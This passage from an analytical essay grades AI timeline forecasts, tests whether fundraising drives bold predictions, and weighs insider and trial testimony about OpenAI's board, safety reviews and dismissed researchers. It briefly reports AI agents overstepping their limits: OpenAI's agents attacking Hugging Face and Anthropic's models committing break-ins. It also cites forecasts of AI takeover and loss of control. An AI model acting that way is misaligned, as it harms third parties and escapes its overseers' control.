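which is slightly worse than a failed forecast made with 95% confidence. These forecasters were overconfident that progress would be slower, though many people already considered them alarmists.

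That score isn't final, because the 80% is a guess and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the true figure is 1.5, AI's contribution was only 1.4 times, and the event they had given less than a 4% chance did not happen. One surprise is also weak evidence of a bad method. Greenblatt's estimate for the year was too low as well, but he and Kokotajlo's group relied on much the same evidence, so their errors are not independent.

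The *AI 2027* group has graded its forecasts more openly than the labs have graded theirs. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. By November, however, METR's estimates implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario.

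The only forecast in AI Forecast Ledger that has come true so far is that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on it against the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. When they recorded the bet in 2022, Yudkowsky gave the event a chance of at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. Yudkowsky won, though he had also considered it unlikely. At 16% and 8%, their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better.

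Christiano has since become much more alarmed. He now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions to METR's study. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he found many sceptics too.

Larger panels gave even later dates. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in June 2026, experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Their bar for AGI was high, since a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel had to agree that AGI existed. The forecasts of the panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions, had moved in the same direction as everyone else's. Their most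 common description of AI changed from the technology of the decade to the technology of the century.

Forecasters outside the labs still have reasons to skew their dates. Lifland and colleagues used their November revision to call for a pause in AI development, and an alarming date strengthens the case for one. A better reason to trust them is that they publish probabilities and then check them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its yearly predictions, but it doesn't give probabilities for them. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether that 48% hit rate reflects excellent calibration, as it would if the forecasters had been about 50% sure each time, or poor calibration, as it would if they had been 90% sure.

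### Bold dates and fundraising

If investors' demands produce bold forecasts, they should be more common when a company needs money, and some of the timing fits. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, Altman announced the goal of an AI research intern on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing for a share sale on June 1. Three days later it published a paper on AI that builds its own successors, which Rentier Digital argues was part of the sales strategy. The paper did present Claude's abilities favorably, but it came with a call for a global pause, which would be a strange request if the company only wanted to attract buyers.

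Electrek (2026) makes the same charge against Musk, whose claims about AGI at Tesla that March came after two years of falling car sales. But his best-known forecast doesn't fit this charge well. He told Tangen, an investor, to expect it around the end of 2025, but he had already named 2025 on social media a month earlier, so he didn't invent the date for an investor. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists six failed predictions by Musk, four of them about self-driving cars, from a promise for 2017 to the launch of a robotaxi service in Austin. He seems to be optimistic whether or not he is raising money.

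Amodei made his March 2025 forecasts no more than a week after Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion. They were too late to help with that round, though they could have helped with the next one, and they came more than a year before the share filing. His date for powerful AI was close to the one in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group published a month later. That group was not selling shares, so if Amodei was too optimistic about speed, some people without that incentive were too.

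These coincidences prove little because AI companies raise money so often. Suppose a lab closes a round, files for a share sale or announces a large investment three times a year, and a researcher counts every forecast within 30 days of such an event as close to it. The three periods cover 183 days, or half the year. Half of the lab's forecasts would then be close to fundraising even if it chose their dates at random, and the chance that at least eight out of ten would be is

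(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

In some months, almost any forecast would count as close to a filing. Your AI Reference (2026) dates SpaceX's public filing to May 20, 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic's confidential filing.

A better test of whether fundraising influences forecasts would start by collecting every forecast in which the leaders of several labs gave a date, including the unremarkable ones, and recording the audience and exact wording. Researchers would then compare each predicted date with what independent forecasters expected the week the forecast was made. They would need this comparison because a breakthrough could both shorten a lab's honest forecast and attract investors, so the two would coincide even if neither caused the other. They would also need to know when talks with investors began, which few companies publish, because a company's need for money is greatest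 before it announces a deal.

The most revealing test of a company's forecasts would be to compare them with the dates in its own spending plans. In 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei could believe his forecast and still budget cautiously, because a company that spends everything in expectation of an early date can go bankrupt if that date slips by a year. In the same interview, he said progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a reasonable margin for a forecast about AI, but it is at least twice as long as the period he had allowed for AI to write 90% of the code.

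## What insiders say about boards, lawyers and review before publication

People who worked at a lab sometimes know who wanted a claim to be firmer or softer, which forecasts and published documents rarely show. Former directors and staff of OpenAI have accused its leaders of misinforming the board, trying to skip a safety review, holding back unwelcome research and punishing people who talked to outsiders. None of them describes an investor, a board or a regulator asking OpenAI to sound more certain about risk.

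Managers can press a lab's staff for certainty, silence or favourable results. Suppose again that a test puts a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task at 40%, with a range from 25% to 55%. Telling the evaluators to publish only the 40% is pressure for certainty, telling them to withhold the test is pressure for silence, and agreeing to publish only a figure below 30% is pressure for favourable results. Any of these could leave readers too confident, but only the first fits Manski's account of clients who want a single number.

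| Witness | Basis of the account | Possible interest | Supporting documents | Pressure described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, former OpenAI director | First-hand, partly under oath | Lost her board seat in the dispute | Screenshots that executives sent the board, by her account | To keep the board uninformed |
| Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief | First-hand, under oath | Briefly replaced Altman as chief executive | None reported | To skip a safety review |
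| Tom Cunningham, former OpenAI economist | His own message, but WIRED got it from unnamed sources | Now works at METR | The message and a company memo | For favourable results |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | First-hand, not under oath | Leads a group that warns about AI | None reported | For silence |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, former OpenAI safety researchers | First-hand, not under oath | OpenAI fired them | Their own letter | For silence |
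| Joe Benton, former Anthropic safety researcher | First-hand, not under oath | Was about to join METR | None | Competition, with no complaint about edited findings |

### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner, one of the directors behind the decision, gave her reasons in a podcast the following year. She said Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*).

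Toner is a good witness on the ChatGPT launch because she only has to remember how she learned of it. Her claim about safety processes is more serious and harder to check, because an outsider would have to compare what Altman told the board with how the processes worked at the time.

Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dispute, replied to Helen Toner that the law firm WilmerHale had conducted an extensive review for an independent committee of the board and concluded that the earlier board did not fire Sam Altman out of concern about product safety or security. A longer version of his statement, quoted in *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, also rules out concern about the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* objected that Taylor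 had not addressed Toner's specific claims.

Taylor and Toner could both be right. Soon after the dispute, Toner wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow the company's work, according to Fortune (2023). A board can dismiss a chief executive because it can't trust what he says, even if it has no reason to think any product is unsafe. Taylor's summary of the review explains why the directors voted as they did, but it doesn't settle whether Altman had misinformed them.

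Toner repeated some of this under oath in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If that is right, even a fully candid chief executive could not have given the directors a firm answer about safety. The directors would have needed to know how weak the tests were, and Toner complains that they were told too little in general.

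### Sworn testimony from the 2026 trial

Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. AI Directory reports that another executive, Jason Kwon, gave her a different account, and that she sent the model to the safety board anyway.

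Murati's account is better evidence than most, because she took part in the conversation, checked the claim with a colleague and could have been penalized for lying. She still could not know whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood the lawyers. In either case, she describes pressure to avoid a review rather than to overstate its findings. Avoiding the review would have left OpenAI with less evidence about the model.

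Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. If that was the model Murati meant, her account contradicts the lawyer's claim. David Schizer, a former law school dean, told the jury that no board should accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000. He assumed that its lawyers would prove their factual claims, so his opinion is not evidence that those claims were true.

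Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said GPT-4 went into use in India before its safety review. According to CryptoRank, she thought the model itself posed no major risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes it knew people were following reliably. Under cross-examination, she conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This makes her look less partisan, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness.

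Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that she had believed OpenAI's nonprofit structure was built "to resist pressure from investors". But it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman told it. She also accused him of lying to another director by saying that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policies, from the board. McCauley knew what she had wanted, but she may have had to rely on the other director for what Altman said. If she is right, Toner's published criticism put her board seat at risk, and that kind of risk pressures directors to stay silent.

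The best document from the trial is a memo that OpenAI's co-founder Sutskever wrote to the board in 2023, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He wrote it before the lawsuit, so he wasn't trying to influence the case. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and said in court that he had been trying to save the company. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman rejected the accusations.

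Several people have accused Altman of the same thing, but their accounts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. If Sutskever was mistaken about something in 2023, the directors who listened to him may have repeated the mistake under oath three years later.

The jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so it never decided who was right. The judge had also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), so they had little reason to ask how OpenAI worded its public claims about risk. The 2023 board may also be a poor guide to the present one, whose safety committee has delayed a release, according to the committee chair's testimony.

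### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing studies of the economic harm AI might do. WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter, and at least two members of the economic research team had resigned, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

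Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI maintained that its economists still published rigorous work. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that the company also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope.

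Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Cunningham now works at METR, whose work matters more if people distrust what labs publish about themselves. But he wrote his message for colleagues, who knew the team and could have contradicted him. Kwon's memo is consistent with both sides' accounts. An executive can ask for solutions without suppressing anything, but an economist with a gloomy draft would infer from such a memo which results were welcome. A draft that OpenAI had refused to publish would be much better evidence than either the message or the memo.

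If Cunningham is right, the pressure was for favourable results. Suppose the team finished 20 studies, half of them reassuring and half worrying, and OpenAI published all ten reassuring ones but only four of the others. The reassuring share of the published studies would be

10 / 14 ≈ 71%,

although the true share was 50%. Each study could describe its own uncertainty perfectly, and readers would still come away too optimistic about jobs.

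OpenAI may not treat its safety tests the same way, because California requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. No comparable rule covers its research on unemployment, so it has more freedom to leave out bad news about the economy.

### Researchers who left or lost their jobs

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading lab to "underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too great. He did not accuse Anthropic of blocking or editing his findings. This is some evidence that it didn't, since he was about to join METR and was asking for more transparency, and a suppressed result would have been his best example. But a duty of confidentiality could also explain why he didn't mention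 one.

His main complaint was that labs can stay silent without anyone noticing. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He also vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, saying Hubinger is sincere when he puts the chance of extinction above 10%. This supports the idea that Anthropic's researchers believe their own warnings, but it doesn't show how the company chooses the wording of a risk report.

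*More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Such concerns are a good reason to leave a lab, but they are not evidence that the lab interfered with anyone's research.

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang around the start of October 2026. Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their own investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. In an interview with Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired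 OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, he and Balesni said OpenAI had punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with outside evaluators. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

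A real breach can also serve as a pretext. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She acknowledged that she had access to the inbox, but said she had once needed it for work and had failed to get the IT department to remove it. Outsiders could judge the dismissals better if they knew whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar breaches. Even without knowing that, colleagues who suspect that talking to METR is dangerous will share fewer doubts with outside reviewers.

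People who resign or lose their jobs are not typical of a lab's staff, and an anonymous survey would give a fairer picture. Staff who fear for their jobs may not trust a promise of anonymity, but survey researchers have a way round this. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether anyone has asked them to remove a doubt from a report. If 58% say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from heads, so the true share is roughly

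(0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 16%.

No single "yes" would incriminate anyone. The same survey could ask separately about requests to withhold a result or make it look better.

### Communications staff and lawyers

Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the most direct account of review before publication. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish, and estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He was well placed to notice both changes, but he gave no example of a paper that was changed, so it is unclear whether reviewers wanted fewer warnings or fewer statements of doubt.

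Some review happens. Before the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character, he showed the company's communications staff a long post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He disclosed this in the post and said he was speaking only for himself, but did not mention whether the staff had asked for changes. Many employers would want to see such a post in advance, and the practice affects calibration only if reviewers remove doubts that the writer wanted to keep.

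None of these witnesses describes a lawyer rewriting a statement about risk, although legal caution is a good explanation for much of the wording in a prospectus. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence against this explanation, because a company can usually keep its lawyers' advice secret, even in court.

Anthropic made one firm claim directly to Congress, writing that the break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic gave the public much the same explanation in July, so Congress may not have asked for that certainty. If a request prompted the letter, its wording would help to show whether Congress did.

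### What boards formally receive

Anthropic's rules give its directors little reason to demand a firm verdict. Executives normally approve a risk assessment before the board hears about it, so they seldom have to persuade the directors. OpenAI's safety committee is a better safeguard because it can delay a release, but that power also gives staff who want to launch a model more reason to sound certain when they speak to the committee.

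A board depends less on how executives present evidence if it can commission its own. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive but, by Toner's account, had no good way to find out whether his safety processes worked. An auditor reporting to the board could have told them whether those processes worked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such an audit of risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet done so in August.

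Whether the Trust uses that power will depend on how independent its members are. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and has since stepped down to work for Anthropic, the company announced. A trustee who hopes for a job there has some reason not to demand an audit that executives would dislike. Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he held back for that reason, but requiring trustees to wait two years before joining the company would remove most of the doubt.
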